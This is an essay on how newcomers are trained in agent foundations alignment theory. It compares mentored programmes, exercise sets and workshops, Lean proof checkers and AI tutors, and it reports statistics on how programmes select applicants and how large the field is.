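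A participant can explain every term and contribute to every discussion without being able to find a new argument or write a useful definition. The weekly sessions don't test these skills, so organisers leave them to a project at the end. Ngo expects participants to spend at least ten hours on theirs over four weeks. They can summarise existing work, reimplement a paper or try something new, and he advises them not to spend much time polishing their presentations. Ten hours may be enough for participants to learn whether they enjoy research, but few people could produce an original result in agent foundations in that time.

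BlueDot now has a separate project course. For participants who aren't comfortable coding, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* suggests writing something instead, such as a blog post reflecting on an earlier course or on ways to contribute to AI safety. Those who can code have more ambitious examples to follow. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists write-ups that include a reproduction of a study on whether language models will try to persuade people of harmful things, and an attempt to audit and extend a sycophancy benchmark. These projects can show that someone can do empirical research, but a reflective blog post is much weaker evidence that someone can do conceptual research.

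BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* reports that BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. Like ARENA's job figures, these numbers have no comparison group, and they don't separate researchers from people in other roles, or theorists from experimenters.

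## What do workshops and mentored programmes teach that exercises do not?

Researchers usually learn to choose questions through some form of apprenticeship. A doctoral student, for example, spends years watching a supervisor take up, restate and drop problems. Students can't learn much of this from an exercise, because its author has already chosen the problem and how to state it.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. He thought apprentices pick it up by watching and imitating a master, and that they can learn rules the master isn't aware of following.

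Kabir Kumar, who runs a small alignment group called AI Plans, interviewed several agent foundations researchers in 2025 about how they work. Kumar's rough notes in *Sponsorships* (2025), a planning file, describe an apprenticeship in detail. Norman Hsia had joined a project led by Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant. Demski gave the participants a reading list and met with them weekly, both as a group and individually. Before each individual meeting, Hsia wrote a page about what to discuss. Much of this writing led nowhere, but it gave Hsia possible starting points.

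The project was about *tiling*, which concerns when an agent would trust a successor. Another participant suspected that an assumption in Demski's theory was wrong, and constructed a realistic case in which it failed. After some back and forth with Demski, a version with a weaker assumption worked, but the mathematics became very complicated. Much of the new mathematics then turned out to be wrong, but the result held without it. Strengthening a different assumption allowed them to remove even more of the mathematics. Demski also found a gap in the logic.

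A student who met the finished theorem in a problem set would see only the assumptions that were kept. They could learn to prove it without learning why those assumptions are there, or that a suspicion about one of them was worth following up.

Conversations with experts can also change what a researcher works on. Cole Wyeth, another of Kumar's interviewees, wanted to extend what AIXI could value. To do this he invented a type of integration, then realised that under some conditions it was equivalent to an existing one. Talking to Kosoy led him to look into imprecise probability, which allows a belief to be a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The paper took a quarter of his time for a year, but Wyeth thought it would have been impossible in three months of full-time work, because one needs to sit on an idea and take breaks.

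### MIRI's summer programmes

MIRI began running a summer programme in 2015 with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. According to the organisers' announcement on LessWrong, the first programme would last three weeks and go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants.

The next programme lasted 16 days and had fourteen participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), they spent four days on CFAR's material, two on MIRI's research agenda, and three on activities such as forecasting practice, planning future research and individual conversations with MIRI researchers. Although the programme was meant to teach research, they spent only three days working on research topics together.

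MIRI (2018) reported that the programme received over 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. The 2018 programme was more mathematical and ended with participants producing many new analyses. Six interns also attended it as part of a ten-week stay at MIRI, where they worked heavily on tiling. MIRI (2019) said it wanted the fifth programme, in August 2019, to produce thinkers who can "locate a good question, sniff out promising threads".

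MIRI hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme. In *Final fundraiser day* (2015), MIRI's staff called Garrabrant one of its most impressive participants. In the same post, they announced the hiring of Mihály Bárász, who had attended MIRI's earliest workshops and was the lead author of a paper on programs that use provability logic to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

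These outcomes are impressive, but Garrabrant was already finishing a doctorate in mathematics, and Bárász had a perfect score from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three weeks probably did less to improve Garrabrant's mathematics than to introduce him to MIRI's problems and let MIRI get to know him. MIRI called the programmes useful for identifying future hires, although their main purpose was to develop skills.

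### Iliad's conferences and fellowships

Before Iliad taught the Intensive, it ran conferences on mathematical alignment. About 120 people attended the first, in Berkeley in 2024. Iliad (2024) invited participants to propose and lead their own sessions and also planned organised tracks on subjects such as agent foundations and causality. Iliad (2025) used the same format for a second conference in August 2025, and a third followed in August 2026.

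A newcomer who proposes a workshop session soon finds out whether anyone wants to discuss the idea. This is a rough check on their choice of problem, and it depends on experts being present.

Iliad also tried to check work more carefully by publishing a set of papers from the 2024 conference. It asked each person who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random. Iliad (2025) reported in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that reviewers therefore often assessed work outside their expertise, and that keeping a consistent standard was harder than expected. The nine papers took more than eight months to appear. For the next issue, Iliad planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and twice that for an exceptional one, because it considered researchers' time the scarce resource. If experts find it this hard to judge finished papers, they will find it even harder to judge a beginner's half-formed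 proposal.

Some meetings are much smaller, such as Agent Foundations 2026, which Iliad planned for about 35 people over five days in March at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The topics included decision theory, causality and logical induction. A local student asked whether to apply despite having nothing to contribute. The organisers encouraged the student to apply, but warned that space was limited and made no promises.

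Conferences last only a few days, so in early 2026 Iliad tried a six-week residency in London with PIBBSS, another organisation that brings researchers into AI safety. In the call for applications, PIBBSS (2025) asked mainly for people with doctorates or postdocs in subjects such as mathematics and theoretical physics. Each resident would work with a mentor and finish with a research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to funders.

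The call listed 35 possible research directions and marked 20 as more developed. The other 15 included embedded agency, tiling, and how agents can be made up of smaller agents, all central to agent foundations. Residents who chose one of these 15 would have to do more of the development themselves. A proposal is a suitable end product for this kind of research because a resident can practise choosing and stating a problem without having to solve it in six weeks.

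Iliad then split the pilot into the Intensive, which teaches, and the Iliad Fellowship, in which people do research with a mentor. People who do very well in the Intensive may go on to the Fellowship. Iliad set the first Fellowship at three months, from June to August 2026, to give fellows time to produce substantial research, and followed it with a cohort from September to December. Iliad (2026) then added an 11-week cohort starting in October and 14-week cohorts starting in November and December, because it had many good applicants and thought advanced AI might arrive soon. This rapid growth shows demand for mentoring, but Iliad hasn't yet published results that would show how well the mentoring works.

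### Theory at MATS

MATS is much larger than Iliad's programmes, but most of its research is empirical. Its theory track for autumn 2026 lasted ten weeks and included Demski's work on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. According to MATS, Demski by default meets each fellow for an hour a week and holds a two-hour group meeting. He and each fellow aim to settle on a topic by the second week, so fellows practise choosing one.

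Demski expects a fellow's suitability to be roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". By this measure, someone who scores 5 out of 10 on both skills would be more suitable than someone who scores 9 on one and 2 on the other. Demski reasons that a strong mathematician without philosophical skill might struggle to tell which assumptions and theorems are useful. Problem sets can train mathematical skill, but learners who do only problem sets get little philosophical practice.

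Other theory mentors offer more time. Fellows at ARC meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and often two or three. The mentor of a stream on how groups of agents interact planned to be available in person about two days a week.

Thomas Larsen, who helped with the infra-Bayesian exercise sheet, took part in MATS with Wentworth in 2022 and with Soares in 2023. In a testimonial for MATS, he estimated that he learned more than three times as fast as he would have in the likely alternative, studying infra-Bayesianism alone. He would have chosen that subject because he liked maths, without a view of which parts of alignment mattered. The testimonial is a good description of what mentoring can add to exercises, but MATS chose it, and people can't easily estimate how fast they would have learned otherwise. Larsen now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, so he is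 not an example of a newcomer who stayed in theory.

Mentored fellows have also produced theorems. MATS's *Winter 2024* page lists a paper by Ali Cataltepe and Kosoy about "string machines", a way of describing computations with diagrams. They proved that these machines run in polynomial time under certain conditions, so the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the input.

### Three months to get started at Dovetail

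Dovetail is a small agent foundations group that pays newcomers to do research. Its first fellowship began in late 2024. Its leader received 14 applications and accepted three people, who joined a fourth from an earlier project. The fellows worked about 1,000 hours in total, at $25 an hour.

Dovetail's leader wrote in a retrospective that they had spent most of the three months getting up to speed, as had the participants in the earlier project. They had published four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. The leader thought empirical projects of similar length often led to papers because people could train a small model, run an experiment and report whatever happened. In agent foundations, useful progress seemed to take longer than three months.

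The leader, who had not produced a result in three years of research, also wondered whether lack of skill was partly to blame. The four fellows worked on four different projects, which was too many for the leader to follow in technical detail. The leader thought some fellows would have been equally happy with projects that let them work together more. The fellowship still went well enough to be extended by four months.

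Dovetail (2025) planned a ten-week format for its next fellowship, with two leaders and four to six other people. Fellows would spend about six of those weeks learning how the concepts relate to the research problems, and some could stay for a year. The suggested projects are examples of how a mentor can set work that falls between an exercise and an open problem. One was to adapt a theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, who proved that an agent's environment can be reconstructed from its behaviour if the agent is good enough at a wide range of goals.

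Suppose a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and we ask an agent whether 100 pulls will open the door more than *k* times. If the agent has the best possible chance of being right for every value of *k*, it will answer yes up to *k* = 69 and no from *k* = 70, so we can estimate the lever's reliability from the agent's answers.

The newcomer has a finished proof to imitate but must decide what the new theorem should say. Dovetail reports that one of the fellows, Santiago Cifuentes, extended a result from the same paper to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. Anyone attempting this has to work out how much of an environment they can hope to reconstruct when the agent can't see all of it.

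### Programmes that avoided close mentoring

A mentor may teach newcomers to see the field the way the mentor does. Refine, a programme that the AI safety company Conjecture ran in 2022, tried to produce conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Refine's organiser argued that newcomers to conceptual research struggle to get any feedback, because the main way to get it is to ask other researchers, and they usually don't know any. Participants got feedback on their ideas, but Refine, unlike MATS, didn't match each of them with a mentor.

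Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* gives the programme a score of 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found an opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Refine did better by other measures. The participants published about 25 posts, several researchers thought the participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply, and all five would highly recommend the programme.

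Five people are too few to show that the format can't work, and a new research agenda is a very ambitious target. Refine spent much of its time discussing two of the organiser's own frameworks and giving feedback on ideas. The organiser later thought participants needed more explicit exercises, such as writing out how their research would help, along with early practice in finding flaws in models of alignment and an overview of existing work. With that background, they would have got much more from the mentoring, because the mentor would have spent less effort translating their ideas into terms relevant to alignment.

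AFFINE, a month-long seminar in 2026, had 30 participants. Its organisers thought good mentors were too scarce and close mentoring discouraged independence, so they built an app in which participants could offer to explain a topic to others. They still invited 19 mentors, some only for a visit, to give talks and individual guidance.

The organisers wanted participants to think about the whole problem without worrying about results. At first the participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers really wanted. It helped to tell them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory and that nobody expected significant progress in a month. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment 8.6 out of 10 on average, but AFFINE has no independent measure of whether their thinking improved. For future seminars, the organisers plan a curriculum that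 begins with the hard problems, and workshops in which participants practise building and breaking proposals. But they also want fewer scheduled activities overall, because they believe the most valuable part is standing around a whiteboard and thinking.

### The programme that tried to replace mentors with guides

In 2025 Kumar tried to avoid the shortage of mentors with the Moonshot Alignment Program, which would run for five weeks from 2 August. Participants would spend ten hours a week on what Kumar considered the hard part of alignment, which was getting an AI system to do what people want by methods that would still work for a superintelligence. *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, the call for applications, listed tracks including theoretical and applied agent foundations, and named Demski and Wyeth as mentors.

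Kumar's team planned to write a research guide for each track, based on their own study and interviews with researchers. The pitch to sponsors in *Sponsorships* says in capital letters that the programme was not limited by mentors, but a draft letter to universities in the same file says places were limited by the number of mentors available.

About half of the 298 applicants had PhDs, but the programme started two weeks late and only about 15 people took part. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, published that December, Kumar blamed the delay on two mistakes.

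One was a promise of personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, which covered everyone who applied. Kumar had expected to delegate this, but nobody else on the team had the necessary knowledge, communication skills and free time. A teammate also wrote software to rank the applicants, and fixing it took several days. Reading the applications by hand turned out to be faster. This was poor organisation, and a programme in any subject could have made the same mistake. One commenter pointed out that Kumar could have started on time and sent feedback to rejected applicants a month later. Kumar now plans to promise feedback to only 50 people, avoid last-minute software and allow at least three months for preparation.

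Kumar also mistakenly expected the high-level research guides to be fairly easy to write. Before writing them, the team had to learn the necessary mathematics and then do a lot of reading. The guides took so much work partly because the team lacked this background. Somebody who already knew learning theory could have written a guide to it much faster, and Kumar's plans for next time include learning more maths and asking experienced researchers for help earlier.

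But the very few people who have that knowledge are also the ones who could mentor. Kosoy told Kumar that the main bottlenecks in learning-theoretic alignment research were the number of people working on it, the number available, and the number Kosoy could teach. When Kumar asked who else could mentor, the only name recorded in the notes is Alex Appel, who wrote the infra-Bayesian exercises as Diffractor. Writing a guide would take Kosoy's or Appel's time away from mentoring or research.

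Better guides would probably not have made the plan work for theorists. Kosoy thought that even people with doctorates in mathematics would need at least four months to make progress. Kumar's schedule had teams designing experiments in the first week and building and testing in the next two. That might suit a project on training methods, but not somebody who has to learn a new branch of mathematics.

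### How many people can one mentor teach?

The programmes that give figures for both learners and mentors all have fewer than five learners to a mentor.

| Programme | Learners | Mentors or leaders | Learners per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail, first fellowship | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Dovetail, 2025 plan | 4 to 6 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| AFFINE, 2026 | 30 | 19 | 1.6 |
| MATS, summer 2026 (all subjects) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

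The MATS figures come from its *Summer 2026* page and cover the whole programme, including empirical research and governance. The ratios don't measure how much mentor time each learner gets. AFFINE's visiting mentors, for example, gave each learner much less time than a mentor who meets a fellow every week.

Kumar would have needed about 75 mentors to take all 298 applicants, even at Dovetail's first ratio of four participants per mentor. Kumar estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on the hard part of alignment.

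Written exercises scale much better than mentoring. If Demski took four fellows for ten weeks on his default schedule, he would spend 40 hours in individual meetings and 20 in group meetings. Another four fellows would take another 60 hours. An exercise sheet with solutions might take hundreds of hours to write, but a thousand people could then use it with little further work beyond correcting errors.

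Exercises could also let mentors spend more of their time on research with fellows. Dovetail's first fellows spent most of three months learning introductory material and then had four more months for research. If good exercises had let them learn half of it before they arrived, they would have had about five and a half months for research, over a third more.

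## Can proof checkers and AI tutors supply the missing answer check?

Experts have little time to check newcomers' proofs, but software can now do much of this work. A *proof checker*, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if no step is missing or wrong.

### An exercise with the proof left blank

To set an exercise in Lean, an author states a theorem formally and puts the word `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof should go. The learner has to replace it. For example, Garrabrant's first diagonal exercise, that a list of true/false functions on S with one function for each member of S is never complete, could look like this in Lean:

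```lean
theorem missed (S : Type) (f : S → S → Bool) :
    ∃ d : S → Bool, ∀ s, f s ≠ d := by
  sorry
```

Here `f` is the list, `f s` is the function listed under s, and `Bool` contains only the values true and false. The second line means that there is a function d such that, for every s, f(s) is not d. Four lines are enough to prove it:

```lean
  refine ⟨fun s => !(f s s), ?_⟩
  intro s h
  have h' := congrFun h s
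  simp at h'
```

The first line defines a function d that gives each s the opposite of f(s)(s), since the exclamation mark swaps true and false. The second assumes that d is on the list, under some s. The third applies both d and f(s) to s, which makes f(s)(s) equal to its own opposite, and the last line derives a contradiction from this. A learner who forgot the exclamation mark would get only that f(s)(s) equals itself, and Lean would report that the proof was incomplete.

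A learner can therefore re-run a theory exercise much as they would re-run code. Lean is stricter than a unit test because the theorem covers every set and every list, not just a few inputs. It also accepts any correct proof, however different from the model solution. But Lean can't show a stuck learner whether their approach is a dead end or just unfinished. Learners also have to master the language and spell out steps that a human reader would consider obvious.

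An AI system can help by translating a learner's ordinary written proof into Lean, but it may repair a gap in the proof along the way. A successful check would then show that the theorem is true, which the learner already knew, but not that their own proof was complete.

### What AI systems can now prove

In August 2026, dozens of AI agents running a model from Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, this took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Human checking was much slower. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and he then spent a year repairing it.

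Anthropic's researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem (every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days with three consumer subscriptions. Most proofs in the agent foundations problem sets are far shorter than Vinogradov's, so course authors could probably publish Lean versions of them without much trouble.

Computer-written proofs may not teach anybody much. A mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem thought the computer's version revealed nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A learner would still want a written solution that explains the idea.

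### Agent foundations in Lean

Lean proofs already exist for some of the theory that newcomers study. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) covers von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about expected utility. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) covers results about when preferences can be represented as a sum of separate scores. Its central results depend on a structural assumption. Lean accepts this as long as the theorem states the assumption, so anyone relying on a checked theorem has to read its assumptions.

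The closest thing to a ready-made problem set is *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which studies programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. It includes nine such programs and human-written proofs of what happens in all 45 pairings, counting each program's game against itself. A teacher could replace those proofs with `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, to give learners 45 exercises with an automatic answer check. The project also has an AI pipeline that turns a strategy described in plain English into checked theorems, which a teacher could use to make more exercises.

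One exercise is to work out what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. CupodBot defects only if it finds a proof, within the same limit, that its opponent will defect against it. This exercise is especially good because the problem was open until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved it for a particular proof system.

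If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code, we get CupodBot's. The same swap turns a proof that CupodBot cooperates into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. So either both programs find the proof they are looking for, or neither does. If both did, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had a proof that CupodBot would cooperate, which is impossible because the proof system proves only true statements. Therefore neither program finds a proof, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

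The argument fits in a paragraph, but the whole project is about 159,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote most of them over about two months, while Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and theorem statements. The work also showed which questions don't yet have an answer key, since the outcome of some pairings depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

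According to the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the one thing a proof checker can't guarantee is that a statement means what the mathematician meant. The diagonal exercise shows how easily this can go wrong. If its author wrote `∀ s, ∃ d` instead of `∃ d, ∀ s`, the theorem would be that for each function on the list, some function differs from it. This is true but trivial, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

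The order matters because the same missing function has to differ from every function on the list. In a list of all whole numbers, for example, there is a different number for every number on the list, but no whole number differs from all of them.

Experienced people make this kind of mistake too. In 2026 David Lorell published a Lean proof about natural latents in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. A year earlier, he and Wentworth thought they had a proof, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it.

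Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room. Once we know the room's temperature, one reading doesn't help us predict the other, and we can work out the temperature from either. The temperature is therefore at least approximately a natural latent of the two readings. A natural latent may involve some randomness. Lorell's theorem is that whenever such a random latent exists, some fixed function of the observations is also a natural latent, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. If the original error was 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the new error is at most 1.771 bits, which is more than the information in a fair coin toss. Other people then used AI to reduce the factor of 1,771 to below 7.

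Lorell said his proof wasn't fit for people to read and didn't explain it in prose, so readers had to trust Lean. One commenter worried that the AI system might have proved something other than what Lorell intended. Another had already written his own formal version of the conjecture without AI, and Lorell's proof, with a few additions, established that version too, which is good evidence that Lorell's formal statement was right. But someone who extended the theorem to more than two observations checked the definitions, was satisfied with them, and later noticed that he had proved it for a weaker kind of natural latent than he meant to.

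People also disagreed about whether the theorem matters, which Lean can't settle. Lorell said it looked very useful. One of the people who improved it said he had enjoyed the challenge but didn't think the theorem was particularly important for the wider research agenda.

Lean also can't check whether a definition captures trust, agency or goals. Suppose a learner defines an agent as trusting its successor if it never overrules the successor. An agent with no power to overrule anybody would then trust every successor, including one it believed to be malicious. Lean would accept the definition and any theorem that followed from it. An exercise can partly prevent this by including test theorems. For example, learners might have to prove that their definition doesn't count the powerless agent as trusting, but does count an agent that could intervene and sees no reason to. These theorems would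 work like unit tests, but somebody would still have to think of the cases.

Sometimes a theorem doesn't answer the question people care about. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) discusses a theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt that is closely related to the one Dovetail suggested adapting. Levine points out that recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices doesn't establish how, or even whether, the agent represents that model internally. Anyone looking for the model inside a neural network would need other evidence.

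People also disagree about whether agent foundations needs experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair writes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones, and that he has never felt the need for an experiment. A commenter objected that only experiments can show that a mathematical framework describes anything real, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. Someone else replied that Turing machines and information theory came from similar first-principles thinking. Formalising more theorems wouldn't resolve this disagreement, since both sides can accept every proof.

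### Can an AI model mark an argument?

If a language model could mark conceptual arguments as well as an expert, learners could use it to check their answers to questions that Lean can't handle. Researchers have begun to measure how well models do this. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, experts rate critiques of positions on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. They consider, among other things, how central the attacked point is, how successful the attack is, and whether the critique's claims are correct.

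These distinctions would be useful to a learner even without a model. For example, one could object to the coherence argument on the grounds that no computer can calculate expected utility exactly. This is often true but not central, because the argument is only about how the agent behaves. Thornley's rule for avoiding dominated strategies is a much more central objection.

The research organisation Epoch AI reports how well models do on a version with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. The score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model whose ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the experts' would score 100, even if it rated every argument 20 points too high. A good score therefore shows that a model can put arguments in roughly the right order, but not that it can tell a learner whether their argument is good enough.

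The experts' ratings are also a limited standard. With 2,140 ratings in total, at least 782 of the arguments, more than half, have only one. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, Emery Cooper rated the vast majority, and three other people each rated more than 100 as a check. The raters put great effort into quality, but a model that agreed with them perfectly might still disagree with other experts.

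More capable models generally do better on the dataset, but reasoning at length before answering typically doesn't help. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a model on some of the expert ratings brought its ratings of new critiques closer to the experts'. Most of the improvement was in recognising weak critiques, many of them written by AI. Such training could help an AI tutor warn beginners about bad arguments, but would help less with choosing between two fairly good ones.

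A tutor could also play the breaker in the exercises modelled on ARC's method by looking for counterexamples to a learner's definition. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) tested how well language models do this. Five human experts judged many of the models' counterexamples invalid, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, which was the best model tested but an old one by late 2026. Beginners need a tutor more than experts do, but they would be less likely to notice that a counterexample is invalid, and might abandon a good definition because of it.

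Models should be more reliable where the question has a definite answer. Anthropic tests AI models with 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theory researcher, wrote most of them, and Cooper checked them all. Another 130 questions, kept separate from these questions about ability, ask about a model's attitudes, such as which decision theory it favours. A course for people could separate the two in the same way, with an answer key for what each theory recommends and a discussion of which theory is right.

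### When a model can do the homework

An AI system that can check an exercise can often solve it too. The pipeline in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, for instance, proved 40 of the 45 theorems without help. A finished set of exercises used to be decent evidence that somebody had learned the material, but now it may only show that they had access to a good model. This is a particular problem for programmes that select applicants using take-home questions, as the 2025 learning-theory course did.

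People studying alone have no selector to impress, but they can still lose the benefit of the exercise. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), reviewed 52 studies that could test cause and effect, many on university students. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, though neither use consistently helped.

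In one of these studies, beginners at a Canadian university used AI to generate complete programs. They did well on the coding task but showed limited understanding of the solution.

Another study, by Walker and colleagues, looked at a maths practice platform after ChatGPT came out. Students began to spend less time on text problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. They also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph ones in supervised tests. The researchers suggest that students had used AI to skip some of the practice. Nearly every exercise in alignment theory is text, so students could paste those into a chatbot too.

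AI can also help students learn. American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. In some studies the gains lasted up to a week, though nobody has yet shown that they last longer. Other studies found that AI tutors were no better than ordinary study materials. Students often reported a better experience with AI even when they had learned no more, so an alignment course that relied on satisfaction surveys could overrate its AI tutor.

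Results can differ even between studies by the same researcher. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study in which a little AI-powered maths practice seemed to help struggling middle schoolers, and another in which an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. The economist David Deming read more than 75 studies for *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) and found some cause for optimism, although the early studies had clearly shown that AI without guidelines or guardrails harmed learning. He thinks the problem is temptation, since a chatbot will give students the answer immediately.

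Lean is useful here because it rejects a wrong proof without revealing the right one. A learner could work with Lean alone for an hour, then ask a model for a hint and finish the proof without copying. A course could ask people to explain a proof aloud, or to say what would go wrong if they removed one of its assumptions. These checks take a teacher's time, but much less than reading every proof.

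Teachers may also need to set exercises on different skills. In Duclaux and colleagues' project, people chose the definitions and statements, and AI wrote most of the proofs. Anyone who wants to do that kind of work needs practice reading formal statements critically. An exercise could give learners an English sentence and three Lean versions of it, all with accepted proofs, and ask which version matches the sentence. If one version had its quantifiers in the wrong order, as in `∀ s, ∃ d`, the question would have a definite answer, and learners could check it by finding a case like the list of whole numbers. A model could probably answer this too, but a learner who can't answer it couldn't tell whether the model had proved what they asked for.

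## Does the supply of exercises steer researchers towards empirical work?

AI tools may make it easier to write and check exercises in alignment theory. That would change what people research only if the thesis is right that exercises affect which subject they choose.

The argument is that people can learn a subject alone if it has checkable exercises, and completing them gives quick proof of skill. Training programmes and employers then select people with this proof, some of whom write the next exercises. A subject without exercises would therefore lose newcomers to one that has them, and the gap would widen over time.

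### How strong is each link in the chain?

People can learn interpretability on their own, at least in part, as Wang did with the induction-head exercise. Participants in ARENA 8.0 thought the interpretability week's material would have taken them 2.4 weeks to learn alone, and participants in ARENA's sixth run estimated 3.5 weeks. But one 2026 participant doubted that they would have learned "even 10%" of the curriculum alone, and ARENA's leader, James Hindmarch, thinks few people master the notebooks without a course.

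Anyone can copy a published solution, so programmes set their own tests of skill. ARENA gives applicants a coding test before interviewing them, and MATS used a standard coding test from CodeSignal for several cohorts. Working through ARENA's notebooks involves a lot of programming, so it probably prepares applicants better for these tests than spending the same time on Löb's theorem.

The best evidence about selection comes from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026), which analysed applications from five cohorts. In three of them, people with higher coding scores were more likely to get in. A random applicant who got in had a higher score than a random one who didn't 70 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

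Among participants in the programme, coding scores barely correlated with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts). One reason may be that mentors rated only people who had passed selection, whose scores probably varied less. MATS's analyst still recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

In summer 2026, MATS used a combined score to decide which empirical-track applicants reached the mentors. Machine learning and software engineering made up 28 per cent of the score, mathematics 7 per cent, and research and soft skills the rest. This weighting favours people who have practised programming over people who have practised proofs, as the thesis predicts.

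But the mentors then made their own choices, and interpretability mentors valued mathematics highly. According to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, among applicants with the same other scores, one whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.2 times the odds of being on an interpretability mentor's list. For machine learning engineering, the figure was about 1.3. These estimates are rough because interpretability mentors listed only 41 people, but they suggest that someone who learns mathematics from theory exercises may use it to get into interpretability.

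Experience in AI safety seems to make little difference to whether MATS mentors list an applicant. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of AI safety experience each applicant had, such as courses and research programmes. Applicants whom mentors listed had a higher count than those they didn't list only about 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. However, a fault in the application form meant that MATS couldn't reliably tell which courses people had taken, so ARENA might still help applicants more than the average course does.

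There is little evidence that ARENA graduates write new exercises. The newest ones came from its founder, Callum McDougall, and two staff members. Graduates help in other ways. Liza Tennant of Google DeepMind, who took part in the fifth run, returned to speak during the reinforcement learning week, and participants can talk to graduates who now work in the field. The *Framing Practicum* reader who went on to write an exercise is a clearer case of a learner becoming an author, but in conceptual work.

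### How much of the field is theory?

By every available count, agent foundations is tiny. The table compares it with the two subjects that ARENA's learners can practise most easily.

| Measure | Interpretability | Evaluations | Agent foundations or similar theory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 657 | 55 (dangerous capabilities only) | 27 | 2,328 |
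| Staff of active technical safety organisations, 2025 | 122 | 100 | 8 | 604 |
| SPAR projects, spring 2026 | 25 | 30 | 3 | 137 |

The paper count covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR (2019 to 2026), ICML (2019 to 2026) and NeurIPS (2019 to 2025). A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts, and assigned each of these to one of 17 subjects. Interpretability papers outnumber agent foundations papers by 24 to 1.

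The count misses a lot of theory because much of it appears on forums. Thornley's argument about coherence theorems and Lorell's theorem about natural latents were both forum posts. It also seems to miss a lot of empirical work. It includes only nine papers on AI control, although a research organisation, Redwood Research, specialises in it. AI control is about getting useful work safely from AI systems that might be working against their developers.

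Most of these papers probably have nothing to do with ARENA. The people who made the count also searched the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026 for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed a link in only 150. The search will have missed some links, but many of the authors probably came from ordinary machine learning research, where people already knew how to run experiments. They could have taken up interpretability without doing any alignment exercises.

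The staff figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimates the number of full-time workers at each organisation from its website, LinkedIn and published work. It lists four agent foundations organisations: MIRI with 10 people, Dovetail with 5, Kosoy's group CORAL with 2, and Orthogonal with 1. MIRI's entry ended in 2024, so the other three account for 8 of the 604 people at active organisations.

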